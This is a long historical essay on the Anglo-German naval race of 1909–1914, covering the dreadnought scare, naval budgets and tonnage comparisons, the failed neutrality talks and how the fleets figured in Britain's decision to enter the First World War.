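Seligmann's best evidence against this is a private letter that Sir Alfred Winsloe, one of the admirals on the Board of Admiralty, wrote on 19 January 1909 to Jackson, who had left the board. Winsloe had no reason to mislead a former colleague, and he gave the same figures that ministers later gave Parliament: Germany would have seventeen dreadnoughts by April 1912 and could have twenty-one. Four days earlier, the admirals on the board had signed a statement vouching for the acceleration, and they made it known that they would resign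 together if the cabinet ignored them.

McKenna's conduct is also hard to explain as a trick. He was a former Treasury minister known for wanting to cut defence spending, and Asquith had given him the Admiralty largely for that reason. But he now threatened to resign unless he got more ships. Fisher's statements are weaker evidence, since he said whatever suited him at the time. But he had accepted cuts in earlier years, and in 1909 he fought for six ships and then for eight, which lost him some support in the cabinet.

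So they seem to have believed what they told the cabinet. Seligmann also cites an internal Admiralty paper of January 1913, which still recorded that Germany had conditionally awarded the two contracts in the autumn of 1908. This is weaker evidence, because nobody now disputes that the contracts went out early, and the paper does not show that anyone had sincerely expected seventeen German ships.

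Lloyd George was partly right about the contractors. The Admiralty discounted Mulliner because his firm wanted orders, but so did Dawson's firm, Vickers, which was far larger. The Admiralty seems to have trusted Dawson because he had once been a naval officer. What he saw from the ice at Danzig was real enough, but a man in his position had no reason to look for signs that German yards were slow.

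### Eight ships and a budget

The cabinet was badly split, with Lloyd George and Winston Churchill leading the opponents of a large programme. It compromised by budgeting for four dreadnoughts and asking Parliament for the power to order parts for four more if Germany's progress made them necessary. The Conservatives wanted all eight at once and moved a vote of censure. Crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." Grey replied that waiting until July to place an order would not delay the last of the ships.

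In July McKenna announced that Britain would build the second four dreadnoughts. He had no new proof of German acceleration, though Italy and Austria-Hungary were now planning dreadnoughts too. Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight.

The naval estimates rose from £35.1 million in 1909–10 to £40.6 million the next year, which McKenna called a gigantic total (Hansard (1910)). Seligmann says the extra spending led directly to Lloyd George's "people's budget" of 1909, which raised taxes on large incomes and introduced new taxes on land. The government also had old-age pensions to pay for, so it would have needed more revenue in any case. The House of Lords rejected the budget in November, which led to a general election in which Mulliner's complaints became an issue.

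### Whether the scare brought war nearer

According to power transition theory, a leading state that expects a rival to overtake it may be tempted to attack first. Britain had unusually clear grounds for this temptation in March 1909, when it had five dreadnoughts in service and Germany had none. Balfour told the Commons that nothing Britain did now could add a ship before November 1911, and he expected Germany to be ahead well before then. If his figures were right, Britain would never have a better chance in a war with Germany.

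Yet neither he nor the ministers facing him suggested fighting. Both sides called Germany a friendly power and argued about how many ships to order. Britain could still outbuild Germany, though it would be expensive, and it had a large fleet of older battleships in the meantime. A government without those resources might have seen much more danger in the same figures.

The scare damaged trust. That March, according to a report in Papers Past, members of the Reichstag's budget committee demanded to know why Tirpitz and McKenna disagreed about German building rates. The chancellor and the foreign minister refused to attend. Count Reventlow, a German naval writer, denied that Germany had given the assurance Asquith described and boasted that its yards could build faster still. Grey admitted during a debate that such debates fed suspicion in both countries. He proposed that the two admiralties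 exchange information directly through their attachés, because assurances passed through foreign offices and ambassadors would never settle doubts about the actual speed of building.

Phillip Karber, in his foreword to Skold's *The Race with No Finish Line* (2023), notes that Britain won the battleship race and war came anyway. The five years between the scare and the war make it hard to blame the scare for the war. More immediately, the scare led Chancellor Bülow to ask whether Germany should offer Britain a slower rate of building or a smaller fleet, and years later Tirpitz was still complaining that Bülow had deserted him.

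## How Britain kept its lead and the race slowed, 1909–1914

Bülow resigned as chancellor in July 1909 but Tirpitz stayed, and Germany went on ordering four capital ships a year until 1911. Britain ordered eight in 1909 and five in each of the next two years. By August 1914 it had a safer lead in dreadnoughts than during the scare, though a much smaller lead in total warship tonnage than in 1900.

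| Date | Total warship tonnage | Dreadnoughts completed | Dreadnoughts built, building or ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 3.7 to 1 | none | none |
| 1906 | no figure | 1 v 0 | 7 v 2 |
| 1910 | 2.3 to 1 | 10 v 5 | 27 v 17 |
| 1912 | no figure | 25 v 16 | 36 v 23 |
| August 1914 | 2.1 to 1 | 28 v 17 | 45 v 26 |

British figures come first, and battlecruisers count as dreadnoughts. The tonnage ratios come from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). The counts of completed ships up to 1912 are sums of the yearly lists in *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*. Those lists enter most classes under a single year, so the 1912 counts are slightly too high for both navies. The 1914 counts of completed ships come from *Naval Strength*, in a newspaper of 3 August 1914 on Papers Past. Up to 1912, the last column is the sum of each country's annual programmes and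 the two battlecruisers that Australia and New Zealand paid for. Its 1914 figures come from Bönker in 1914-1918-online.

### How far the gap closed

Between 1900 and 1914 German tonnage rose from 285,000 to 1,305,000, and British tonnage from 1,065,000 to 2,714,000. Germany's fleet grew much faster in percentage terms, so the ratio of British to German tonnage fell from 3.7 to 2.1. Yet Britain's lead in tons almost doubled, from 780,000 to about 1.4 million.

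Winston Churchill, who became First Lord in October 1911, told the Commons in March 1912 that percentages were a reasonable way to compare navies in peacetime, but that in war they should be compared "by subtraction" (Hansard, *Navy Estimates 1912-13*). He expected two efficient fleets to destroy each other roughly ship for ship, leaving the larger one in sole possession of the sea. By that reasoning, if Britain had sixteen ships against ten, it would have six left. Under Lanchester's model, it would have about twelve.

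Churchill added that old ships would gain value as the new ones sank: "When the Ace is out, the King is the best card." He said Britain would be relatively stronger if every dreadnought in the world sank that night. The newspaper count of August 1914 narrowly supports him. It gives Britain sixty-seven battleships of all kinds and Germany thirty-nine. Without dreadnoughts, Britain has thirty-nine and Germany twenty-two, a ratio of 1.77 to 1, compared with 1.65 to 1 in dreadnoughts.

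Britain's lead in dreadnoughts built or on order was smallest early in 1909, when it had twelve and Germany had nine, a ratio of 1.33. The eight ships of that year's programme and two from the dominions then raised the ratio to about 1.6, where it stayed. The apparent rise to 1.73 in 1914 probably reflects battleships that British yards were building for Turkey and Chile, which the navy took over. Without them, Britain had about forty-two, including those paid for by the empire, and the ratio is again 1.6.

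Other counts for 1914 differ. The table on History Learning Site, which appears to go by launch dates, lists twenty-nine British battleships and seventeen German, excluding battlecruisers. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* lists thirty-four British dreadnoughts and twenty-four German, including ships still being finished. Skold counts only ships that ranked as first-rate in the year in question, and puts Germany at 68 per cent of British strength. Tirpitz had wanted 67 per cent. He reached it on Skold's count and on the count of thirty-four to twenty-four, which gives 71 per cent, but not on completed ships alone (61 per cent) or on Bönker's figures (58 per cent). The counts that favour Germany leave out the most powerful ships then under construction, most of which were British.

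Tonnage figures vary even more. McKenna's official totals, in Hansard's *Effective Fighting Ships Tonnage*, give Britain a lead of 6.4 to 1 in 1900, 4.3 in 1906 and 3.8 in 1909. McKenna and Kennedy give nearly the same German tonnage for 1900, but McKenna's British figure is over 800,000 tons higher. From 1906 he left out the older and smaller ships, so part of the fall after 1900 comes from the change in what he counted. Every series shows Germany gaining on Britain but not close to catching up.

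Germany fell behind in some types of ship. Skold finds that the two navies had almost equal numbers of torpedo boats and other small attack craft in the mid-1890s, but that from 1899 Britain had on average twice as many.

### Bigger guns

*Dreadnought* could fire 6,800 pounds of shell to one side at once. According to a table from the Churchill Archives Centre, *Colossus*, finished in 1911, could fire 8,500 pounds, because its designers had placed the turrets so that all ten guns could aim the same way. Six of the eight ships of the 1909 programme carried 13.5-inch guns instead of 12-inch ones. The larger guns fired 1,250-pound shells, so the battleship *Orion*, which had ten of them, could fire 12,500 pounds. Germany's *Kaiser* class, begun at about the same time, had ten 12-inch guns and could fire roughly 8,900 pounds.

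The 13.5-inch gun made Britain's earlier dreadnoughts look old, as *Dreadnought* had done to the battleships before it, but Britain's entire numerical lead came from ships that carried the new gun. In the lists up to the end of 1912, Germany has sixteen dreadnoughts with guns of 12 inches or less, and Britain has fifteen. Britain also has ten ships with 13.5-inch guns and Germany has none, so any advantage from the bigger gun added to Britain's lead in numbers.

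Comparing gun sizes alone overstates the difference between individual ships. The *Kaiser* class had waterline armour up to 14 inches thick, two inches more than *Orion*'s, and could withstand more damage.

For the battleships of 1912 Churchill moved up again, to 15-inch guns firing shells of about 1,920 pounds. By his later account, he committed the ships to this gun before anyone had made one, and worried a good deal about what would happen if it failed. The gun worked, and Germany did not begin its first battleships with 15-inch guns until around the start of 1914, more than a year after Britain.

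Larger ships cost more to build and to run. The three *Orion*-class battleships built by private yards cost an average of £1.73 million each and the battlecruiser *Lion* £1.94 million, both without guns or ammunition, according to Hansard's *Battleships (Cost)* (1912). Churchill estimated in March 1912 that Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million by not building three capital ships, or at least £2 million each. Three of the earlier *Nassau* class had averaged £1.83 million. The British navy was also replacing ships of 15,000 to 20,000 horsepower with ships of 70,000, and Churchill expected the extra fuel to cost about £900,000 a year.

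He also opposed ordering any ship early, a policy that suited a country with fast shipyards. He told the Commons that a battleship could benefit from the latest ideas until the navy signed the contract, and that from then on it was going out of date.

### Who could pay

British naval estimates, the sums the navy asked Parliament for, rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914. With Skold's figures, we can compare the burden on Britain and Germany relative to gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's people produce in a year.

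| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Defence spending as a share of GNP | 2.2% in 1898, 3.2% in 1913 | 2.3% in 1898, 3.7% in 1913 |
| Navy's share of defence spending | 55% in 1898, 64% in 1914 | average of 14% in 1892–98, 27% in 1899–1913 |
| National debt | £634 million in 1898, £661 million in 1914 | £113 million in 1898, £225 million in 1914 |
| Debt as a share of GNP | 34% in 1898, 28% in 1914 | 7% in 1898, 10% in 1914 |

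Britain more than doubled its naval budget while paying off over £100 million of the debt it had in 1903, just after the war in South Africa. It held the army's budget flat, so the navy received practically all the growth in defence spending after 1905. New taxes in 1909 helped pay for the increase. Churchill began his March 1912 speech by praising the "wonderful fertility" of the 1909 budget, which had let the navy grow without further taxes or borrowing.

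Britain paid most of the cost of each year's ships in later years. A minister explained in July 1912 that the 1912–13 programme would cost about £12.5 million, but that the navy needed only £2.5 million of it in the first twelve months (Hansard (1912)). British spending therefore kept rising after Britain and Germany had begun to order fewer ships.

Germany had trouble raising revenue, although it had much less debt than Britain and until 1913 usually spent a smaller share of its income on defence. The imperial government relied mainly on indirect taxes, which raised prices and hit workers hardest, and the Social Democrats opposed both the taxes and the fleet. When Bülow tried to extend the inheritance tax in 1909, the landowners' party turned against him and the Reichstag voted it down. The government borrowed instead. Britain's Liberals faced similar opposition to their own taxes on the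 rich that year, but got them passed after an election and a constitutional crisis.

Skold describes Britain as "financially on the ropes" and thinks it missed its best chance to borrow heavily and outbuild Germany decisively. That description is hard to accept because, by his own figures, Britain was paying off debt during the arms race. It had money in reserve, and German politicians could see that.

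### The talks of 1909–1911

Bülow's successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted better relations with Britain. Soon after taking office, he proposed that Germany build the ships already in its navy law over a longer period. In return, Britain would sign a political agreement, which Bethmann hoped would keep Britain neutral if Germany went to war with other countries.

Grey wanted a naval agreement first, and he did not want to promise neutrality at all, since France and Russia would conclude that Britain had abandoned them. Slower German building did not tempt him much, because Germany would still end up with every ship in its naval law, and its building rate was already due to fall to two ships a year in 1912. According to Weapons and Warfare, Britain was prepared to cancel four of the eight ships of 1909 if Germany agreed to talks.

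Two British general elections in 1910 interrupted the discussions. The governments made most progress on Grey's plan to exchange information through their naval attachés, which might have prevented another scare like that of 1909. They had not settled the details by July 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir to press France for compensation for its takeover of Morocco. Lloyd George warned in a speech that Britain would not let others ignore its interests. Germany settled for territory in central Africa, and many Germans blamed Britain for the humiliation.

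### Haldane in Berlin

Tirpitz saw his opportunity to limit the drop in the building rate. He asked for six extra capital ships over six years, which would hold the rate at three a year. Bethmann and the treasury, who wanted to save money and avoid a quarrel with Britain, got his request cut to three extra ships.

The London banker Sir Ernest Cassel and the Hamburg shipowner Albert Ballin arranged for a British minister to come to Berlin before Germany published its new navy bill. The cabinet sent Haldane, who had studied in Germany and spoke German well. He arrived on 8 February 1912, the day after Wilhelm told the Reichstag to expect the bill. On 9 February, while Haldane was meeting Wilhelm and Tirpitz, Churchill said in Glasgow that a navy was a necessity for Britain but more of a luxury for Germany, which caused an outcry in the German press.

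Tirpitz offered to delay the three extra ships but would not give them up. Haldane also brought home a copy of the bill, and the Admiralty's experts found its other provisions more worrying than the ships. The bill provided for about 15,000 more men and a third squadron permanently in service. Germany would be able to keep far more of its fleet ready to fight at any time of year, so the British would have less warning of an attack.

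The talks then broke down over neutrality. The German draft committed each country to benevolent neutrality if the other became involved in a war and could not be called the aggressor. Grey offered to promise only that Britain would neither make an unprovoked attack on Germany nor join in one. The difference would have mattered in a war between Germany and Russia, because Germany's plan for one began with an invasion of France, whoever had started the quarrel. Under its own draft, Germany could have claimed that Russia was the aggressor and demanded British neutrality while it defeated France. Grey's text would have left Britain free to help the French.

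Grey's promise was of little use to Bethmann, who did not expect Britain to attack Germany unprovoked but worried that it would join a war that had begun on the continent. But Britain would have made a poor bargain by ruling that out in return for a concession on three German battleships, which it could outbuild anyway.

The historian Gerhard Mollin asks why British leaders were so unyielding from 1910, when they had just concluded that their naval superiority was secure. That security seems to be a large part of the answer. A government that feared losing the race might have made concessions to slow it, but this one mainly wanted to save money. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept an agreement that left it worse off and Tirpitz could block any that Bethmann made. But Tirpitz's power depended on Wilhelm, and Bethmann offered his resignation over the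 bill that March. If Grey had promised neutrality, Bethmann might have won. Berlin tied the naval question to the political one, and Britain would seriously discuss only the naval one.

### Sixteen to ten

Germany's bill, published on 22 March 1912 and passed by the Reichstag in May, raised the planned fleet from thirty-eight battleships to forty-one. Four days before its publication, Churchill had told the Commons exactly how Britain would respond.

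Churchill first gave up the two-power standard. He said it had made sense when the next two strongest navies belonged to France and Russia, which might well have fought Britain together. The danger now came from one large navy under one government, concentrated close to Britain, and the next-strongest European fleet added little to it. Some people had kept the standard by counting the United States as the second power, but Churchill thought it no longer made sense on those terms.

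Churchill announced the 60 per cent standard in its place. Britain would have 60 per cent more dreadnoughts than Germany, or sixteen for every ten, as long as Germany kept to its existing law. He said the Admiralty had been following this rule for some years. He thought the ratio was safe for the moment because Britain had so many good pre-dreadnoughts, but that it would have to rise as these lost their value.

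For any ships that Germany added to the law, Britain would build two for one. Churchill set out the programmes for the next six years:

| German law | German ships | British ships | British ships for each German one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 | 21 | 1.75 |
| Two ships added | 14 | 25 | 1.79 |
| Three ships added | 15 | 27 | 1.80 |

Each extra German ship would therefore slightly worsen Germany's ratio to Britain and leave it one more ship behind. Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, quotes Churchill's view that nothing would dishearten Germany more than proof that with all its efforts "she will only be more hopelessly behind". Churchill also promised to cut the British programme if Germany cut its own. In 1909 Britain had armed against a wrong guess about the German programme, but now Germany could work out in advance how Britain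 would respond to each of its choices.

The threat was believable because Britain had the money, and in the first two years Britain ordered the ships it had announced, four in 1912 and five in 1913. In February 1913 Lord Charles Beresford, a retired admiral and an opponent of the government, asked whether Britain would have a 60 per cent lead in completed dreadnoughts at the end of March, and Churchill said that it would (Hansard (1913)). The count of twenty-five to sixteen for the end of 1912 gives a lead of only 56 per cent, but it includes German ships that joined the fleet later in 1913.

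### A holiday from building

In the same speech of March 1912, Churchill suggested that neither country start any capital ships in 1913. He expected Germany to begin three that year and Britain five. If Germany did not build its three, Britain would not build its five, which he said was more ships than he expected the Germans to hope to destroy in "a brilliant naval action". No treaty would be necessary, because each parliament could vote for the pause.

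Churchill estimated that each ship cost £2 million or more, so a one-year pause in building would have saved Britain at least £10 million, considerably more than it would have saved Germany. It would also have fixed the naval balance at a point that suited Britain. Wilhelm sent word through Ballin that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. A pause would have forced German shipyards and Krupp to dismiss skilled men, and Tirpitz could hardly have told the Reichstag that his law was binding after suspending it for a year. Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913, without success.

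Bönker considers all the talk of naval holidays after 1912 to be propaganda. A public offer did help Britain blame Germany for the next programme. But Churchill was also under pressure from his own party to spend less, and would have welcomed the savings. He made the offer in open debate, though, to a German government that had just failed to get the political agreement it wanted, so Germany was unlikely to accept.

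In February 1913 Tirpitz told the Reichstag's budget committee that he could accept the ratio of sixteen to ten. The concession was small, since ten ships to sixteen is 62.5 per cent and his old target was two-thirds, but he had never before accepted a British figure in public. Grey was unimpressed, and privately thought Tirpitz was being agreeable because the German army was about to need the money.

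### The army comes first

Grey had a point. After the Agadir crisis German generals complained that the fleet had taken money from an army that might have to fight France and Russia together. Russia was rebuilding its forces after its defeat by Japan. In the autumn of 1912 Serbia and its allies defeated Turkey in the Balkans, which strengthened the enemies of Austria-Hungary, Germany's only dependable ally. The Reichstag passed one army bill in 1912 and a much larger one in 1913, which added well over 100,000 men.

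According to Skold's figures, the navy's share of the increase in German defence spending fell from 66 per cent in 1911 to less than 9 per cent in 1912 and less than 2 per cent in 1913, although total defence spending grew by 38 per cent in a single year.

The Reichstag approved a special levy on property to pay for the 1913 army bill, with the votes of the Social Democrats, four years after it had refused to tax inheritances. Germany's parties could therefore agree to tax the rich when they thought the country was in danger and the Social Democrats preferred the tax to the alternatives. They had never agreed in this way over the fleet, least of all after Britain made clear that it would match every ship.

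The German fleet kept growing. Germany ordered two capital ships in 1912 and three in 1913, as the amended law required, and it had to find crews for the third squadron. Churchill had predicted in 1912 that the rising cost of pay, pensions and fuel, which weighed on every large navy, would eventually slow German building. The army's demands slowed it first, but the growing cost of running the existing ships also made it harder for Tirpitz to ask for more.

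### When the race was decided

Bönker's view that the race was decided almost at once depends on his dating the open race from the German amendment of 1908 and the British response of 1909. The figures from then on support him. Britain's lead in dreadnoughts on order rose at once and never fell back to its level of early 1909, and the British government had secured the money by April 1910.

The result was much less certain in the years before. If the Liberals had ordered only the four ships that Lloyd George and Churchill wanted in 1909, and then kept to five a year, Britain would have had twenty-eight dreadnoughts built or on order by the spring of 1912, including the two from the dominions, against Germany's twenty-one. That lead of 1.33 to one would have been no better than during the scare, and without the dominions' ships it would have been only 1.24 to one. Skold thinks that even in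 the actual race Britain was in real danger of losing its pre-eminence by its own historical standards. He counts thirty-nine first-class British capital ships against eight German ones in 1898, nearly five to one, and a lead of less than one and a half to one in 1914. Britain also kept up its strength in the North Sea partly by relying on France in the Mediterranean.

The German navy's leaders did not admit that they had lost the race. British ministers could not treat it as won, because Britain would keep its lead only while Parliament kept paying for it. Every March the First Lord had to justify another programme by comparing the British fleet with the German one. In 1912 Churchill made the comparison in detail and apologised for doing so. German newspapers reported these debates, and Tirpitz used them to support his own requests.

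Public ceremony had a similar effect. Both governments turned ship launches and fleet reviews into patriotic spectacles that drew huge crowds, and Bönker, drawing on the historian Jan Rüger, argues that these kept feeding hostility after the contest over ship numbers had ended. By 1912 shipbuilding on both sides had become fairly predictable, and diplomats were learning to work around the race. The failed neutrality talks had meanwhile given each government a more serious reason for distrust, because they showed that Germany badly wanted Britain to stay out of a continental war and that Britain would not promise to do so.

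## The fleets and the decisions for war, 1912–1914

Grey had refused to promise Germany neutrality in the spring of 1912, and by December his refusal had become a pressing problem for the German leaders. Serbia's victories over Turkey had alarmed Austria-Hungary, and Russia was supporting Serbia. If Austria-Hungary and Russia fought, their alliances would bring in Germany and France. On 3 December Haldane, now lord chancellor, warned the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, that Britain would probably side with France. According to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial*, a popular history series, Wilhelm called the warning a "moral declaration of war".

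### Tirpitz asks for a delay

On Sunday 8 December Wilhelm summoned Tirpitz, two other admirals and General Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to his palace. He did not invite the chancellor or the foreign secretary. The best-known account comes from the diary of one of the admirals, Georg von Müller, in *The “War Council” (December 1912)*.

Wilhelm said that Austria had to deal firmly with the Serbs and that Germany would have to fight if Russia supported them. After Haldane's warning he no longer believed that a war could be limited to Russia, so the fleet had to prepare to fight Britain. He wanted submarines to attack British troopships near Dunkirk and in the Scheldt, and minelayers to work as far as the Thames, but Müller recorded no task for the battleships. Wilhelm also told Tirpitz to build more submarines quickly.

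Moltke considered war inevitable, and "the sooner, the better". Tirpitz answered that the navy would like it postponed for a year and a half. Moltke replied that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would get worse because Germany's opponents could afford to arm faster. The meeting ended there, and Müller thought it had produced "almost no results". He noticed that although Moltke wanted war soon, he had not proposed an ultimatum to Russia or France.

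Germany finished widening the Kiel Canal in June 1914, a year and a half after the December 1912 meeting. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders had planned a war of aggression from the time of that meeting. Mulligan (2016), in *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, describes the furious reaction of conservative colleagues such as Gerhard Ritter, who thought the documents could be read in other ways. Wilhelm's remarks, for instance, could be evidence of a plan or of an impulsive temper. Historians still disagree about the meeting.

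The diary is strong evidence of what Moltke wanted but weak evidence that Germany was waiting for its fleet. Over the next year and a half Britain's lead in completed dreadnoughts grew slightly, so the delay left the German navy no better placed for a battle. The wider canal added no ships. Germany also gave the army nearly all of the new defence money in 1913, which would be a strange choice if the government were timing a war by its navy. At the one recorded meeting where German leaders considered the fleet in discussing when to go to war, the fleet was an argument for waiting.

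### Vienna, Berlin and the Russian army

A Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary's leaders blamed Serbia, which they already feared because of its appeal to the empire's South Slavs, and decided to crush it. Mulligan cites the historian Samuel Williamson, who argues that they pushed for war on their own initiative, though they could not have attacked without German support. The balance of battleships in the North Sea had nothing to do with their decision.

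Germany promised its support in early July, knowing that Russia might fight. Its war plan largely explains why it took that risk. The German army was not strong enough to attack France and Russia at the same time, so it meant to send most of its troops west, defeat France in about six weeks and then move them east by rail. This could work only if Russia mobilised slowly. But Russia had adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about two-fifths by 1917, and it was using French loans to build railways towards its western frontier. Each year it would be able to field more men sooner, until the German plan no longer worked.

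In May 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that there was no alternative to a preventive war while Germany "could still more or less pass the test", according to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*. Brock (2014), in *Achieving the seemingly impossible*, finds that the general staff saw 1914 as virtually its last chance of dominating Europe. Both arguments concerned armies and railways. Nobody in Berlin could have hoped that a war over Serbia would improve Germany's position at sea, where the most likely result was a British blockade.

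Niall Ferguson argues in *The Pity of War* (reprinted in part in The Concord Review's *World War One*, 2024) that German leaders gambled on war because they believed they were losing the arms race. He thinks a small disadvantage, or even a forecast of one, was enough to persuade them. The forecast that frightened Moltke was about Russia.

The German navy's behaviour that July also fits badly with the idea that Germany timed the war to suit its fleet. Much of the battle fleet was cruising off Norway, and Tirpitz was on holiday in Switzerland. Fischer's supporters can answer that the government kept up its summer routine to hide what it was doing. It is harder to explain why a government that thought its fleet was ready tried so persistently to keep Britain out of the war.

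*Lewis Harcourt's Journal of the 1914 War Crisis*, the historian John Young's transcription of notes by the British colonial secretary, records some of these attempts. Albert Ballin, who had helped arrange Haldane's visit to Berlin, asked Churchill over dinner whether Britain would stay neutral if Germany took only colonies from a defeated France. A few days later Bethmann officially proposed much the same thing, and promised to respect Dutch neutrality and restore Belgium's after the war. Grey refused at once. On 3 August he heard of one more offer, that the German fleet would not attack the north coast of France if Britain promised neutrality.

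That spring, Moltke had complained that "our people" were counting on a British declaration of neutrality that would never come. But Bethmann had reason to hope, since most of the British cabinet wanted to stay out of the war until the last weekend before Britain entered it.

Tirpitz had built the fleet to make Britain hesitate to fight Germany. British ministers did hesitate in July 1914, and Harcourt wrote down their reasons. Lloyd George reported that bankers in the City were aghast, and that northern manufacturers expected closed mills, hungry workers and revolution within a week. Other ministers did not want to fight over Serbia or feared that the public would not support a war. Harcourt recorded nobody arguing in these discussions that the German fleet was too strong to fight.

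### The naval arrangement of 1912

The German fleet affected where Britain and France kept their ships. When Germany decided in 1912 to keep a third squadron permanently in service, the Admiralty wanted more battleships in the North Sea at once, and the quickest source was the Mediterranean. Fisher, who had retired but was advising Churchill, explained in June that the margin in the North Sea required the move, according to Mental Floss. That September the French navy minister announced that six battleships would move from Brest to the Mediterranean, which would bring the French fleet there to eighteen (Papers Past's *Control of the Seas*). France would look after the Mediterranean for both countries while Britain looked after the Channel.

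The move to the North Sea had begun long before this. Krause (2026), in *Anglo-French Military Planning*, notes that Britain had three-quarters of its battleships in home waters by June 1905, when Germany had not yet begun building any dreadnoughts. France had its own reasons for leaving Brest. Its likely opponents in the Mediterranean were Austria-Hungary and Italy, and it needed to bring troops from North Africa. Six older battleships at Brest could hardly have stopped the German fleet anyway.

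Grey was careful to keep the arrangement from becoming an alliance. In a letter to the French ambassador, Paul Cambon, on 22 November 1912, he wrote that the disposition of the two fleets was "not based upon an engagement to co-operate in war". If either country expected an unprovoked attack, the two governments would discuss whether to act together. The letter left Britain legally free, but everyone involved knew that once the French had moved their ships, British neutrality would leave the French coast open to Germany.

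Of the steps that led Britain into the war, this one owed the most to the naval race. The German navy bill of 1912 caused Britain to redeploy its fleet, which gave France a new moral claim on Britain.

### The promise of 2 August

On 27 July Harcourt counted eleven ministers, including himself, who might join a "Peace Party" and break up the government rather than go to war. By the morning of Sunday 2 August Germany had declared war on Russia and German troops had entered Luxembourg. Before the cabinet met that day, Harcourt and Lloyd George told Asquith that they spoke for eight to ten colleagues who would not go to war merely because Germany violated Belgian territory.

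The cabinet then sat for nearly three hours. Grey insisted on telling Cambon that Britain would stop the German fleet if it came into the Channel or through the North Sea to attack the French coast or shipping. John Burns, the president of the Board of Trade, resigned over it. Lord Beauchamp, another opponent of war, felt at lunch that Grey's supporters had "jockeyed" them into the decision, and Sir John Simon, the attorney general, thought they should have resigned with Burns.

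Harcourt disagreed, although three days earlier he had prayed he could still smash the cabinet. He thought Britain had an interest in keeping a German force off the French shore of the Channel. A determined opponent of the war could accept the promise because it was about the sea and committed no soldiers. The government later told the House of Lords that it wanted to keep the fighting out of the Channel, much as Americans would want to keep it out of the Gulf of Mexico (Hansard's *The European Crisis*).

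Grey gave the Commons a fuller argument the next day, recorded in Hansard. He said that if Britain stayed silent, France might have to bring its fleet home from the Mediterranean. Italy was neutral but might not stay so, and Britain no longer kept enough ships there to deal alone with a combination of other navies. If Britain then had to fight, its Mediterranean trade would be in danger when it had no ships to spare. Britain's concentration against Germany had made it dependent on the French fleet, so neutrality was riskier than it would have been ten years before.

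Some people, then and since, have concluded that this commitment to France brought Britain into the war and that Belgium was mainly an excuse. The final chapter of *The Millstone*, a study of British policy in the Mediterranean on the site Flamborough Manor, examines the claim that the commitment first moved the cabinet away from neutrality, and calls it deceptively simple. The order of events partly supports the claim, since the ministers agreed on the Channel that morning and on Belgium only in the evening. But Germany could easily have met the condition. Brock points out that its battle fleet was not designed to operate far from its bases, and on 3 August Lichnowsky pledged that it would not attack the French coast, though Grey doubted that he had the authority to say so. If Britain had cared only about the Channel, it could have accepted the pledge and stayed out, but Grey called it "far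 too narrow an engagement".

### Belgium and the opposite coast

On Sunday evening the cabinet agreed that a "substantial violation" of Belgian neutrality would compel Britain to act. Britain, Germany and the other great powers had guaranteed that neutrality in 1839. The word "substantial" mattered because British soldiers had told ministers in 1911 that a German army would probably cross only the south-eastern corner of Belgium, and the Belgians had hinted that they might do little more than protest. Harcourt's group was prepared to overlook such a march, but not a permanent occupation.

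At seven that evening Germany demanded free passage through Belgium and gave the Belgians twelve hours to reply. They refused, and their king appealed for help. Liberals who had opposed fighting for France or Russia were willing to defend a small country under attack, and opposition in the cabinet collapsed. Burns and Lord Morley left, but Simon and Beauchamp withdrew their resignations. Britain sent Germany an ultimatum that expired at 11 p.m. on 4 August.

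Germany went through central Belgium because its generals thought it the best way to beat France quickly, and they had new howitzers heavy enough to break the forts at Liège. The navy had no influence on the route. The invasion of Belgium, which united the British cabinet, therefore resulted from the army's plan and would have happened even if Germany had owned no battleships.

The concern over Belgium reflected an older fear that one country would dominate the continent. Grey asked the Commons to imagine France beaten, followed by Belgium, Holland and Denmark, until a single power controlled the whole coast opposite Britain. On 2 August, Asquith wrote that it was against British interests for France to be wiped out as a great power (*Asquith's notes, 2 August 1914*, From the Heart of Europe). Only one of the six considerations he listed, the use of the Channel as a hostile base, involved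 the German fleet.

The balance of power and the naval race were still connected. Britain had won the race partly because Germany also had to pay for a large army. If Germany beat France and Russia, it would need that army less. The navy had been getting about 27 per cent of German defence spending, and raising its share to half would have almost doubled its budget without a new tax. Grey told the dominion prime ministers in 1912 that Britain might lose command of the sea if Germany dominated Europe, and that "the naval position underlies our European policy". Paul Kennedy quotes the speech in The New York Review of Books as evidence that the German fleet made British ministers much less willing to risk a German victory.

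Several ministers also agreed to the war imagining that it would be mainly naval and fairly cheap, which they could do only because Britain was so far ahead at sea. Grey told the Commons that with its powerful fleet Britain would suffer "but little more" by fighting than by standing aside, because European trade would collapse in either case. McKenna had suggested in cabinet that Britain could best answer an attack on Belgium by cutting off German ocean traffic. On 3 August Harcourt asked Asquith in a note whether he contemplated sending an army to France. Asquith wrote back, "No, certainly not," but within days the government had decided to send one.

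None of this resembles a British preventive attack. Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was safe, so it had no reason to strike before Germany caught up, and ministers tried hard not to start anything. Harcourt worried that Churchill might attack the German fleet without asking anybody, and he urged Asquith to forbid Churchill to move ships. On 2 August Simon asked Churchill whether he had given such orders, and Churchill said no. Two days later Harcourt got the cabinet to order ships in the Mediterranean not to fire on the German battlecruiser *Goeben* until Britain and Germany were at war.

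### Ten years of hostility

If the race helped to cause the war, it probably did so by damaging relations between the two countries. Historians disagree about how much that mattered. Kennedy's *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980) traces the rivalry back to 1860 and treats the fleet as a central part of a wider conflict over trade, empire and German ambitions in Europe. Ferguson concluded in *The Pity of War* that Britain had won so decisively that it is hard to call the race a meaningful cause of the war.

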